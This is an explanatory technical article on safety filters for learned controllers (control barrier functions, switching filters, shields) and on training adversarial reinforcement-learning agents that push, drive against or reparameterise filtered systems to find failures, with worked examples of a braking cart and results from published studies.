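# Adversarial reinforcement-learning agents that test controllers behind safety filters

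## Safety filters and how a filtered controller can still fail

A safety filter is a program that runs between a controller and the machine it controls. At every control step, it checks whether the controller's command would move the machine towards a forbidden state, then passes the command on, alters it or replaces it. Engineers use filters mostly where they do not trust the controller, often because it is a neural network whose behaviour nobody can predict from its weights. A filter works without information about the controller's internals, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, describes filters as independent of the control policy.

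Most filters come with a proof that the machine will stay out of the forbidden states, but the proof depends on assumptions that can fail in the physical world. Adversarial testing is one way to find out how easily they fail. An engineer uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score, to train a second program, the adversary, to make the filtered machine fail. The adversary may push the machine, play an opponent or choose the surroundings. The weaknesses it can exploit depend on how the filter works and what its proof assumes.

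### States, margins and a cart

The *task policy* is the controller that pursues the goal. The system under test is the *filtered system*, which consists of the task policy, the filter and the physical machine running together in closed loop. A *state* is the list of numbers (positions, speeds, angles) that describes the machine at one moment, and the *failure set* contains every state that counts as a violation. A *safety margin* is a function of the state that is negative exactly in the failure set. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of signed distance, which is the distance in metres to the obstacle, with a minus sign once the machine is inside it.

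A cart rolls towards a wall at 6 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The failure set is every state with d below zero, which the cart enters if it is still moving when it reaches the wall, and the safety margin is d. Braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 4) = v²/8 metres, or 4.5 m from 6 m/s. So a cart moving at 6 m/s when it is 3 m from the wall is certain to crash, even though its safety margin is positive.

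A filter therefore cannot check only the margin. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the admissible set, where every constraint currently holds, from a smaller control-invariant set, which leaves out the states from which no command can prevent a violation. For the cart, the smaller set is every state with d at least v²/8. A filter has to keep the machine in a control-invariant set, and the mathematics of filters is mostly about finding one and describing it in a form that can be checked quickly enough at every step.

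### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is nonnegative on a safe set and whose allowed rate of decrease constrains the command. In the formulation of Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, h qualifies if in every state x some available command u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h is large, and the machine may approach the boundary fast. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach. At h = 0 it is zero, so the machine may slide along the boundary and go no further.

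The condition at the boundary goes back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Some later barrier methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which is safe but stricter than necessary because it forbids the machine to move any closer to the boundary. The modern condition leaves a working controller most of its freedom. Ames and colleagues state the resulting theorem that any Lipschitz continuous controller (roughly, one whose output never jumps) that satisfies the condition keeps the machine in the safe set, provided the machine starts there and the gradient of h is never zero on the boundary.

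To turn the condition into a filter, let r be the command that the task policy requests. At each step the filter solves

minimise ‖u − r‖² over the available commands u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

and sends the solution to the motors. If r already satisfies the constraint, the solution is r and the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it is the permitted command closest to r. For many machines the command enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes the constraint linear in u and the whole problem a quadratic program, a type that computers solve very quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) reports quadratic-program controllers running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

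For the cart, a suitable barrier is h = d − v²/8 − 0.5, which is the distance left after a full stop, minus a half-metre buffer. If u is the cart's acceleration (negative when it brakes), the rate of change is ḣ = −v − (v/4)u. Full braking, u = −4, makes this zero at any speed, so a permitted command always exists and h is a valid barrier. With α(h) = h, measured per second, the constraint becomes u ≤ −4 + 4h/v. A cart moving at 6 m/s may no longer accelerate once it is 11 m from the wall. At 8 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or harder, and at 5 m it must brake fully. The filter therefore applies the brakes gradually, starting long before full braking is needed.

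### Switching to a fallback, and shields

A switching filter passes each requested command unless it would take the machine out of the safe set. In that case, the filter hands control to a *fallback policy*, a controller designed only to keep the machine safe. In the version that Oh and colleagues describe, a command passes only if the machine would still be in the safe set after that command and the most harmful disturbance in an assumed set. Hamilton and colleagues use an older engineering name for the switching filter, "simplex".

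The better design depends on the task. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call switching the least restrictive in principle because it never interferes early. They also note that it can make a machine chatter and lurch when the task policy keeps driving it back to the boundary. The quadratic program corrects more smoothly and starts sooner.

The cart could use a simple switching filter that passes every command until the distance left equals v²/8 plus the 0.5 m buffer, then applies full braking until the cart stops. At 6 m/s, the filter starts braking 5 m from the wall. The cart needs 4.5 m to stop, so it comes to rest 0.5 m from the wall.

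A third design, the predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, plans ahead. At every step, it searches for a short sequence of commands that begins as close as possible to the requested command and ends in a region already known to be safe. If it finds such a plan, it executes the first command and stores the rest. If a later search fails, it follows the rest of the stored plan, which still leads to the safe region if the model is right.

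A safety filter for a controller that picks from a short list of actions (open or close, left or right) is usually called a *shield*. It uses a formal model or a learned estimate of risk to identify unsafe actions, then blocks or replaces them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model-based kind to reinforcement learning. It describes the machine's surroundings with a coarse model that has finitely many states, treats the surroundings as an opponent that may do anything the model allows, and solves the resulting game in advance. An action is safe if the system can still avoid a violation afterwards, whatever the opponent does. The shield either gives the controller a list of the safe actions or lets it choose freely and overrides the unsafe choices.

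The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, while between 0 and 1 flow out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Solving the resulting game, which has 602 states, produces a shield that prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow and no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank. The 93-litre limit comes from solving the game, since the specification covers only overflow, running dry and the three-second rule.

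### What the proof takes for granted

The proofs for all these designs assume that the model is correct, disturbances stay within a known bound, the optimisation has a solution, the filter knows the true state, and the barrier is valid. The model and the disturbance bound together are treated by Oh and colleagues as an "operational design domain", the range of conditions that the guarantee covers. The cart example shows that a small change in conditions can take a system outside this domain.

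A filtered controller can fail when the filter's model is wrong. Suppose a heavier load cuts the cart's braking from 4 to 3.5 m/s². The cart now needs about 5.1 m to stop, but the filter still triggers at 5 m, so the cart hits the wall at 1 m/s. Similarly, if the tank's inflow can reach 3 litres a second, a valve that opens at 93 litres with nothing flowing out leaves 102 litres to fit in a 100-litre tank. Alshiekh and colleagues state this limit explicitly. In their game, the system wins every run in which the surroundings depart from the model, because the shield has to be correct only where the model holds.

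Sensing errors cause similar failures and are easier to overlook. If the cart's range finder overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.6 m, braking begins at a true distance of 4.4 m, slightly less than the cart needs to stop, and it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. An accurate reading that is a tenth of a second old has the same effect, since the cart covers 0.6 m in that time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, lists three requirements besides a correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

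That last item matters because a quadratic program can have no solution. By definition, a valid barrier always leaves at least one permitted command, so an infeasible program usually means that the designer's h was not a valid barrier for this machine with these motors. This mistake is easy to make with the cart, where the obvious candidate is distance itself, h = d − 0.5. Its rate of change is −v, which does not include acceleration, so the constraint is the same for every command. The standard fix is a high-order barrier, which also constrains a second function built from h and its rate of change. With a gain of 2 per second, that function is 2h − v. At a distance of 3.5 m and a speed of 6 m/s, both functions are nonnegative (3 and 0), so the construction classifies the state as safe. But with the same gain in the second step, the constraint requires braking at 12 m/s², and the brakes can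 deliver only 4 m/s².

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* warned that a construction it proposed for such cases might no longer be valid once the inputs have limits, and left the design of barriers under those limits as an open question. Systematic methods now exist, including the predictive filter's stored plan, but machines with many joints and many simultaneous constraints still run into infeasible programs, as Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe for humanoid robots in *Not an Accident*. When the program has no solution, a filter has no safe command to send unless its designer has provided a rule for that case. In *LEAP-CBF*, So, Yu and Fan (2026) have their filter switch to the fallback policy.

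Wang and colleagues tested how much barrier errors matter in practice on a simulated car with five state variables, simple enough that they could compute the largest possible safe set numerically and compare each method's barrier against it. They then put each barrier into the same type of filter, around the same racing controller, and ran 100 trials of fixed length on a track. There was no adversary or disturbance, so the failures did not depend on an attack. With the numerically computed set, every trial ended without a collision. A high-order barrier misclassified unsafe states as safe at a rate of 25.5%, and only 68% of its trials were free of violations. A second hand-designed barrier had a misclassification rate of 8.5%, and 86% of its trials were free of violations.

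The third hand-designed barrier, which relies on simulating a backup manoeuvre, mislabelled unsafe states at a rate of only 2.4%, yet the car still crashed in 27 of 100 trials. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause was the smooth approximation they used to express this barrier as a single constraint. The result is a good reason to test the closed loop as well as the certificate.

Using a barrier learned by a neural network also requires assuming that the network approximates the true function well everywhere it matters. In the same comparison, learned barriers had safe rates between 99% and 100%, but they carry no guarantee on their own, because a network fitted to samples can be wrong between them. Engineers can recover a statistical guarantee by testing. In a second study, with a more realistic race car, Wang and colleagues simulated a million random starting states for two seconds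 each and certified with near-total confidence that at most 1% of the states in the learned safe set were unsafe. That figure bounds the volume of unsafe states under random sampling. An adversary that can influence where the machine goes could steer it towards those states, even if they make up only 1% of the set.

### An adversary for the cart

Adversaries most directly attack the remaining premise, that disturbances are bounded. A *disturbance* is any influence on the machine that the controller does not command, such as wind, a shove, a slope, or a model error treated as a force. A robust filter requires a command that keeps h from falling too fast under every disturbance in an assumed set. Designers can also train such filters in a game against a simulated opponent. For the cart, allowing for disturbances is a small change. If the designer allows for a push of up to 1 m/s² towards the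 wall, the cart can count on only 3 m/s² of its braking, so the stopping distance becomes v²/6 and the trigger moves out from 5 m to 6.5 m.

The drawback is that the filter now brakes 1.5 m earlier on every approach, including the great majority in which nobody pushes. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the set of disturbances they assume small, but a robust filter protects only against disturbances in that set. In simulations by So and colleagues, a point mass with the same physics as the cart ran behind two robust filters with different disturbance bounds. Short pushes that exceeded the bounds caused collisions under both filters.

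In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a program that observes the state of an environment, chooses an action, and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. Its *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a crash or a time limit. Training repeats many episodes and adjusts the policy to increase the expected *return*, which is the sum of rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Engineers often train policies to perform tasks this way. In adversarial testing, the agent being trained is the adversary. Its actions are the disturbances, and its environment includes the system being tested and that system's safety filter.

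The adversary can add up to 1 m/s² of acceleration towards the wall at each moment. The cart still uses the simple filter that triggers at v²/8 + 0.5, a formula that doesn't account for this push. An episode begins when the cart reaches the trigger point, 5 m from the wall at 6 m/s, and ends when it stops or hits the wall. Without the adversary's push, the cart stops after 1.5 seconds, half a metre from the wall.

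Now suppose the adversary pushes as hard as it can the whole time. The brakes still supply 4 m/s², but the push cancels 1 m/s² of that, so the cart slows at 3 m/s². Its stopping distance grows from 4.5 m to 36/6 = 6 m, a metre more than the distance to the wall. At the wall its squared speed is 36 − 2 × 3 × 5 = 6, so it hits at about 2.4 m/s, roughly 1.2 seconds after the brakes came on. The filter triggered at the point given by its formula and braked as hard as the cart allows, so it did not malfunction.

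The barrier function h shows the same thing. Under full braking it should hold steady, but with the push it falls at a rate of v/4, which is 1.5 m/s at the start. Leaving the safe set is not yet a violation, and Ames and colleagues point out that their condition also drives a machine back towards the set after noise or modelling errors have taken it outside. But recovery needs space and spare force. At the trigger the cart has half a metre of space and no spare force, because the brakes are already fully on. That half metre is enough to absorb a constant push of up to 0.4 m/s².

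## How an adversary is set up: disturbances, opponents and environment parameters

The cart's adversary had an obvious best strategy, which was to push towards the wall as hard as it could. For a walking robot or a car in traffic, nobody knows beforehand which push or manoeuvre will cause a failure, so the engineer has to state the search for one as a problem that a learning algorithm can solve. What the adversary controls and observes determines which weaknesses it can find.

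### The adversary's decision problem

The engineer first freezes the filtered system, so that the task policy and the filter stay exactly as they are throughout the test. Let s be the state, π the task policy, F the filter and w the adversary's action. At each step the task policy requests the command π(s), the filter turns it into u = F(s, π(s)), and the simulator computes the next state f(s, u, w). Since π and F never change, the engineer can fold them into the simulator:

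next state = g(s, w), where g(s, w) = f(s, F(s, π(s)), w)

Only w is left to choose, so the two-player contest becomes a one-player problem of the type that reinforcement learning solves, called a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule (possibly random) that gives the next state, and a reward for each step. The adversary looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of its return, the sum of γᵗRₜ, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ is slightly below 1.

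Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, made this reduction for games between simulated robots, without a safety filter. They argue that the frozen opponent is realistic because engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a controller and then stop changing it. They also explain that the attacker needs trial and error because g contains a controller whose workings are hidden, so even perfect knowledge of the physics f isn't enough to know g.

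The *best response* to a fixed system is the adversary that does the most damage to it. Training only approximates the best response, so the damage a trained adversary does is a lower bound on the maximum possible damage. If a trained adversary finds no failure, a better one might still find one.

When a filter is in the loop, the state s must include the filter's memory. The shield on the hot-water tank tracks the time since the valve last moved, and the predictive filter stores a plan. An adversary that observes only the water level would see the same action work at one moment and fail at the next, with no way to learn why.

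### One round of training

Suppose the adversary can push the cart in either direction, changing its acceleration by up to 1 m/s², and picks a new push every tenth of a second. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) lists three functions a simulator must provide for this kind of search: one to reset it, one to advance it by a step, and one to report whether the run is over.

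Training starts with the cart reset to 5 m from the wall, moving at 6 m/s. The adversary, a small neural network, receives the distance and speed and outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, from which the program draws a random push. The randomness lets the adversary try different pushes and find better ones than its current best. Meanwhile, the task policy requests a command and the filter replaces it with full braking. The simulator applies the braking and the push together for a tenth of a second, then returns the new state and a reward, say 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The steps after the reset repeat about 15 times, until the cart stops or hits the wall.

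At first the adversary's pushes mostly cancel out, and only about 1% of episodes end in a crash. Its entire learning signal comes from those episodes. In the common actor-critic design, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state. If the critic predicts 0.02 before a hard push towards the wall and 0.05 after it, the push turned out about 0.03 better than expected, so the update makes that push slightly more likely in that state. A push that lowers the prediction becomes less likely. After enough batches of episodes, the adversary pushes towards the wall nearly all the time, and because later rewards are discounted, it learns to cause crashes early rather than late.

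Harder problems use the same loop but require more computation. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the controllers under attack. Training used batches of 16,384 steps from eight parallel simulators and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

### What the adversary controls

**Some adversaries apply a disturbance at every step.** The cart's adversary does this, and so do the ones in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which pull on the feet of a simulated walker or the middle of a balancing pole. The designer chooses where the force applies and can aim it at a known weak spot. The adversary can also be given powers that don't exist in nature, such as changing the friction of the floor in mid-stride.

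An adversary can control **another agent's behaviour**, for example by driving a car or moving a robot's body. It then affects the tested system only through what that body can physically do, but it can still be effective. In one game studied by Gleave and colleagues, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of episodes, and a trained adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the adversary with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of the time, so the attack worked almost entirely through what the runner observed, not through contact. A safety filter for traffic has to assume something about other road users, such as how hard the car in front can brake. An adversary driving that car tests this assumption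 and the task policy together.

The adversary can set environment parameters, such as the load, the friction or the starting position, at the start of an episode and then not act again until the episode ends. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues) trains controllers against uncertain simulator parameters of this kind.

Choosing environment parameters is formally a decision problem with only one step, so the adversary has nothing to react to and doesn't have to work out which of many actions caused a crash. The outcome is an unknown function of the parameters, and the task is to find where it is worst. General-purpose optimisers do that directly, and a grid works for a few parameters. If the adversary chooses only the cart's braking power, between 3.5 and 4 m/s², a handful of trials is enough to find that the cart crashes at any value below 3.6. But if it chooses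 one of three pushes at each of 15 steps, there are over 14 million sequences, and it gains a lot from learning which states are promising.

The boundary between a policy and a set of parameters isn't sharp, because an optimiser can also pick a whole sequence of pushes in advance and treat it as one long list of parameters. Much of *falsification*, the search for any input that breaks a stated requirement, works this way. If nothing in the simulator is random and every episode starts from the same state, a fixed sequence can do as much damage as a policy, because the policy would produce only one sequence anyway.

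### What the adversary can observe

The order in which the adversary and the tested system act within a step matters. Pinto and colleagues let both players observe the state and act simultaneously. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator applies the adversary's action first, and the tested system then responds. A designer can also reverse this order, so that the adversary sees the filter's corrected command before acting.

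If the task policy and the filter are deterministic and the adversary observes the full state, the corrected command gives it no new information in principle, because it could learn to predict the command from the state. Observing the command helps when something is hidden or random. For example, a drone's task policy might dodge an obstacle to the left or right with equal probability. An adversary that must choose its gust before seeing the command guesses the direction correctly half the time, while one that sees the command first is always right. If the adversary also observes the requested command, it can compare the two to detect when the filter is intervening, which is a good clue that the drone is near the edge of the safe set.

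A robust filter should withstand an adversary that chooses its disturbance after the command is set, because the disturbances the filter allows for include ones chosen this way. If the adversary causes a violation while staying within that set, then the model, the state estimate or the barrier itself is wrong. But this setup can be unrealistic, since wind doesn't respond to motor commands. A failure that only such an adversary can produce may need an extraordinary coincidence in the field.

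Most testers give the adversary *black-box* access, so it can run the tested system and observe its outputs but cannot see the code, the weights or the barrier function. This suits a company testing a supplier's controller, and it lets one tester work on many designs. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) keeps the flight software strictly black-box, but the surrounding simulator outputs a few useful numbers, including how far the run was from a failure.

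*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) covers simulators that do not reveal their state at all. The adversary's only action is to choose the seed of the random number generator, which fixes every random event in the next step. This makes the simulator deterministic, so the adversary can return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the start. The list of past actions can therefore stand in for the missing state, as *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) points out. However, the adversary cannot predict one seed's effect from another's, whereas an adversary that chooses forces can learn that harder pushes do more harm.

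An attacker with black-box access can also try to approximate the tested policy by imitating its observed behaviour. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) first trains such a copy, then uses what the copy has learned to train the adversary.

### From disturber to tester

The learned adversary began as a sparring partner. In 2000 Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, wanted controllers that would still work when the simulator was wrong. They borrowed an idea from robust control theory, which treats a modelling error as a disturbance and looks for the controller that copes best with the worst one. If z is the machine's error, w the disturbance and κ a constant that sets the price of disturbing, the problem is

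minimise over controllers, maximise over disturbances: the total over time of z² − κ²w²

The maximising player's score rises with errors and falls with the effort it uses. Morimoto and Doya implemented this player as a separate learner, the *disturber*, alongside the actor that controls the machine and the critic that scores the situation.

They tested the method on a pendulum. Near the upright position, where theory gives the exact answer, the learned controller and disturber came close to it. This is useful evidence because on complicated machines nobody can check whether a learned adversary is near the worst case. To test swinging the pendulum up, they trained with a 1 kg weight, then switched to 3 kg and thirty times the friction. The robust controller still swung it up and an ordinary one did not, though the ordinary one had needed fewer swings on the original pendulum.

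Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks and five simulated machines, training the controller and adversary in turns. They also held each finished controller constant and trained a new adversary against it, which is closer to testing because the adversary then measures the controller instead of training it. Controllers trained with an adversary kept more of their reward than those trained without one. Pinto and colleagues attributed this to training on similar adversaries, so the result is little evidence of how the controllers would handle other kinds of attack.

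### A lead car that causes collisions

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, built a tester of this kind for car-following. They tested neural-network controllers without a safety filter. On a straight simulated motorway, the tested controller drives the rear car and tries to stay two seconds behind the car in front. The adversary drives the front car and tries to make the rear car hit it.

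Every 40 milliseconds the adversary receives the rear car's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed and the time gap, then chooses its own acceleration, between −6 and 2 m/s². The reward rises as the gap shrinks. Each episode lasts five minutes or until a collision, on a road whose grip varies randomly between episodes. The limits on speed and acceleration are meant to keep the driving plausible. Kuutti and colleagues criticise an earlier tester that learned to ram the other car from behind at high speed, a crash that would be the tester's fault on a real road.

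They tested two controllers, one trained to imitate recorded driving and the other trained by reinforcement learning. They used four speed ranges for the lead car and did five training runs of 2,500 episodes for each combination of controller and speed range. Both controllers had been trained on lead-car speeds of 17 to 30 m/s, so the other ranges also test how well they generalise.

| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Collisions per run, imitation | Collisions per run, reinforcement learning | Mean episodes to first collision, imitation | Mean episodes to first collision, reinforcement learning |
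|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 0 | 563 | none found |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 0 | 245 | none found |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1.2 | 1,031 | 2,451 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 2.0 | 579 | 922 |

The adversary caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation controller and 16 with the other controller. The collisions showed that the imitation controller kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even when the car in front was already braking hard. The adversary learned to open a gap, wait for the rear car to speed up, and then brake.

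Both controllers had earlier passed a ten-hour test with hand-written manoeuvres without a collision. The imitation controller had looked safer in that test, with a smallest gap of 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 for the reinforcement-learning controller. The adversary reversed that ranking, which is the strongest result here. The comparison of effort is much weaker, because ten hours is only 120 episodes and the adversary took an average of between 245 and 1,031 episodes, or 20 to 86 simulated hours, to cause its first collision with the imitation controller. In ten hours, it would usually have found no collisions with that controller either. The zeros in the table also depend on the training budget. If training had stopped at 2,000 episodes, the 17–35 range would also have shown no collisions for the reinforcement-learning controller.

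### Reusing a trained adversary

The effort of training an adversary would be easier to justify if the same adversary could be used in many tests. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, argue that it can, using the example of a chase on a grid. A search finds that the pursuer can trap the evader in the top left corner by moving up three times and left twice. The same five moves fail if the evader starts in that corner and the pursuer starts in the opposite one, and they will almost certainly fail if the evader can move two cells at a time. A policy chooses each move from the current positions, so it may still work in both cases. The later version, *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023), is meant for software teams that need a quick check whenever the code changes and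 can't run a full search each time.

Theorems support the argument. Let τ be the margin by which the adversary breaks the requirement from one starting state. The reward comes only at the end, after T steps, so a perfectly trained adversary with discount factor γ assigns that state a value of γᵀτ. If the value it assigns to another starting state differs by at most δ, it will break the requirement from there by at least τ − δ/γᵀ. A similar result covers changes to the tested system. If the change never moves the relevant signals by more than ε, and ε is smaller than τ, the violation still occurs.

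Only the first result was tested in a driving simulator, using a hand-written cruise controller, without a filter, behind an adversarial lead car. The frozen adversary caused a violation from 97.3% of 1,225 new starts whose values lay within 0.1 of a known failure. When Qin and colleagues widened the tolerance from 0.2 to 2, they added 1,938 starts but no more violations, so the learned values were a good guide to where the adversary would succeed. However, at a tolerance of 0.1 the formula gives a margin of at least 0.034, which means a violation from every start. Since 33 starts produced none, the adversary was evidently not as close to perfect as the theorem requires.

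Only the grid experiments varied the tested system itself. An adversary trained on a 4 × 4 grid against an evader that moves two cells at a time succeeded from 68% of starts. Against evaders that moved one, three or four cells, its success rate was between 68% and 73%, while a random pursuer's never exceeded about 7%. The adversary's success rate held on a 5 × 5 grid but fell to 9% on a 10 × 10 grid. These results are encouraging for small changes, but changing how far an evader moves is very different from revising a car's braking software.

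Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversary that had been beating it, and that adversary's success fell from 87% to around 10%. A new adversary, trained from scratch against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining, this time by tripping the runner. Developers make changes like this retraining when a test exposes a weakness. Rerunning the old adversary can then confirm that the known weakness is fixed, as a regression test does in ordinary software, but its failure to cause a crash is poor evidence that the change introduced no new weakness.

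### Falsifying scenarios as training material

An adversary is hardest to reuse when the tested controller is still learning and so keeps changing. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues avoid this problem by starting a new search each time. They note that adversaries trained by reinforcement learning suit long episodes, but that the training is tedious and must be repeated for every system. Their adversary is an ordinary optimiser that picks another vessel's whole sequence of accelerations and turns in advance. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already replaced the second learning agent of Pinto and colleagues with falsification, partly to have fewer rewards to tune.

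The controller steers a ship that must give way under the international collision regulations. In every training round, the optimiser tries to build 16 encounters in which the current controller breaks a rule, with at most 320 attempts at each. The other vessel has to obey the rules, so that the fault lies with the controller. A ship can't break these rules without meeting another vessel, so the optimiser first looks for a sequence that produces an encounter, then for one that produces a violation. The resulting scenarios go into a pool of 1,024, from which the controller trains.

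On random test scenarios, controllers trained this way obeyed the rules in 89% to 90% of real encounters, compared with 78% for a controller trained on random traffic. On scenarios built to provoke violations, the figures were about 72% and 36%. However, the share of voyages that reached their goal fell from 75% to around 45%. Some of that drop may come from the training settings, which Müller and colleagues tuned for the ordinary controller and reused unchanged for the others. The controllers trained this way still broke the rules in about a tenth of random encounters, and Müller and colleagues propose adding a safeguard at deployment, with a provably safe fallback controller, as future work.

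## Disturbance agents trained in a game against the controller

A designer can keep training the adversary alongside the controller instead of starting a new search every time the controller changes. Pinto and colleagues did this to make ordinary controllers more robust. Since 2023, researchers at Princeton, joined more recently by colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, have used the same idea to build safety filters. They train a fallback policy and a disturbance against each other in simulation, then build the filter from the result. Most of the evidence from this work therefore comes from testing filters against the same adversaries used to build them, which is a weaker test than using a new adversary. In one experiment, researchers trained new adversaries against finished filters, and the filters did far worse.

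### The safety game

The controller chooses commands, and the disturbance chooses pushes from a fixed disturbance set. The score of a run is the smallest safety margin g along the trajectory. The controller tries to maximize this score and the disturbance tries to minimize it, so the game is *zero-sum*. Because the score is a minimum rather than a sum, a run that enters the failure set even once counts as a failure, however safe the rest of it is.

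The *value* V(x) is the score when the game starts in state x and both sides play perfectly. It satisfies an equation that bears the name of Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of such games in the 1950s:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

Here u is the command, w is the disturbance and f(x, u, w) is the next state. For each command, the inner minimum finds the disturbance that leads to the worst next state. The maximum picks the command whose worst outcome is least bad. The outer minimum compares that outcome with the current margin, because the current margin may be the lowest of the run.

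The cart can brake at 4 m/s² and the adversary can push it towards the wall at up to 1 m/s², so the cart needs up to v²/6 metres to stop, and V is its distance to the wall minus v²/6. At 6.5 m and 6 m/s, V is 0.5 m. If the cart brakes fully and the adversary pushes fully for a tenth of a second, the cart ends up 5.915 m from the wall at 5.7 m/s, and V is still 0.5 m. If the cart brakes fully and the adversary does not push, V rises to about 0.69 m. If the cart coasts while the adversary pushes fully, V falls to about −0.31 m, and from there the adversary can force a crash. Full braking and full pushing are therefore the best moves, and both sides of the equation equal 0.5 m.

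The minimum over w comes after the choice of u, so the disturbance can react to each command. The states where V is at least zero form the largest set in which any controller can keep the system despite such a disturbance. If a designer knew V exactly, a filter could monitor V and switch to the best safety action before V fell below zero.

Engineers can compute V numerically by dividing the state space into a grid and updating every cell until the values settle. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method stops working at about six variables. A drone needs 12 state variables and most legged robots need 30 to 50, according to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024).

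### Learning both sides at once

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) replaced the grid with three neural networks. The critic estimates Q(x, u, w), the smallest margin to expect if the controller applies u, the disturbance applies w, and both then follow their current policies. The other two are the disturbance and the controller, which later serves as the fallback policy.

Training alternates between playing and updating. The program simulates an episode and stores every step. It then draws stored steps at random and computes a target for the critic from each one:

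y = (1 − γ)g′ + γ min{g′, Q(x′, u′, w′)}

The primes mark the next state, its margin and the actions the two policies would take there. This is a discounted version of the Isaacs equation, in which the game ends at the next state with probability 1 − γ and otherwise continues. If γ is 0.99, the next margin is 0.3 m and the critic predicts a lowest margin of −0.1 m from there on, the target is 0.003 − 0.099 = −0.096 m. The target is negative because of the predicted collision, even though the machine is still clear of the obstacle.

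After updating the critic towards its targets, the program adjusts the disturbance to lower the critic's output and the controller to raise it. It updates the controller less often, so the disturbance has time to adapt to each version. A controller trained against only the latest disturbance may learn to resist only that one, so Hsu and colleagues also keep a leaderboard of past policies. They draw each episode's opponent from it, favouring disturbances that have won more often.

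### How close the learned disturbance comes to the worst case

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough for a grid of about 91 million cells. The car drives along a straight road with obstacles, and the disturbance can alter the rate of change of every state variable. They used the grid to compute a reference value function, controller and disturbance, so the learned adversary could be compared with a reference, which is rarely possible.

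The learned controller lost to the reference disturbance from 10.4% of the states that the reference controller could defend. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the reference disturbance with the learned one, the learned controller survived from 12% of the states where it had failed. The learned disturbance missed these failures even though the problem was small and it had trained against the same controller.

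The true share of misses could be higher, because the reference disturbance is the best response to a perfect controller and the learned controller is not perfect. A disturbance computed to exploit the learned controller's mistakes might beat it from more states than the reference disturbance did.

These misses affect how a designer should use the two networks in a filter. A poor disturbance makes the filter unsafe because situations look escapable when they are not, while a poor fallback policy makes it cautious because it finds fewer situations it can escape from. Hsu and colleagues therefore used the learned fallback policy in their filter but not the learned disturbance. Their filter plans ahead with the fallback policy and computes a region containing every position the car could reach under any disturbance in the set. It lets a command through only if that whole region stays clear of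 obstacles.

They compared this design with simpler ones from 395 starting states, with the reference disturbance attacking throughout. The task policy crashed from every one of these states, but the learned fallback policy could stay safe when started from any of them, so every crash with a filter in place was avoidable.

| Filter | Safe rate |
|---|---|
| Sign of the learned critic | 94% |
| Simulated run against the learned disturbance | 99% |
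| Region covering all disturbances, looking 5 seconds ahead | 100% |

The critic also reached 100% when Hsu and colleagues made the filter intervene at a small positive value instead of at zero, but that threshold has to be tuned and the result is unproven. The learned disturbance's 99% is high given how many failures it misses. A filter repeats its check at every step, so it has many chances to detect the danger before the last possible moment.

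### A disturbance that learns faster

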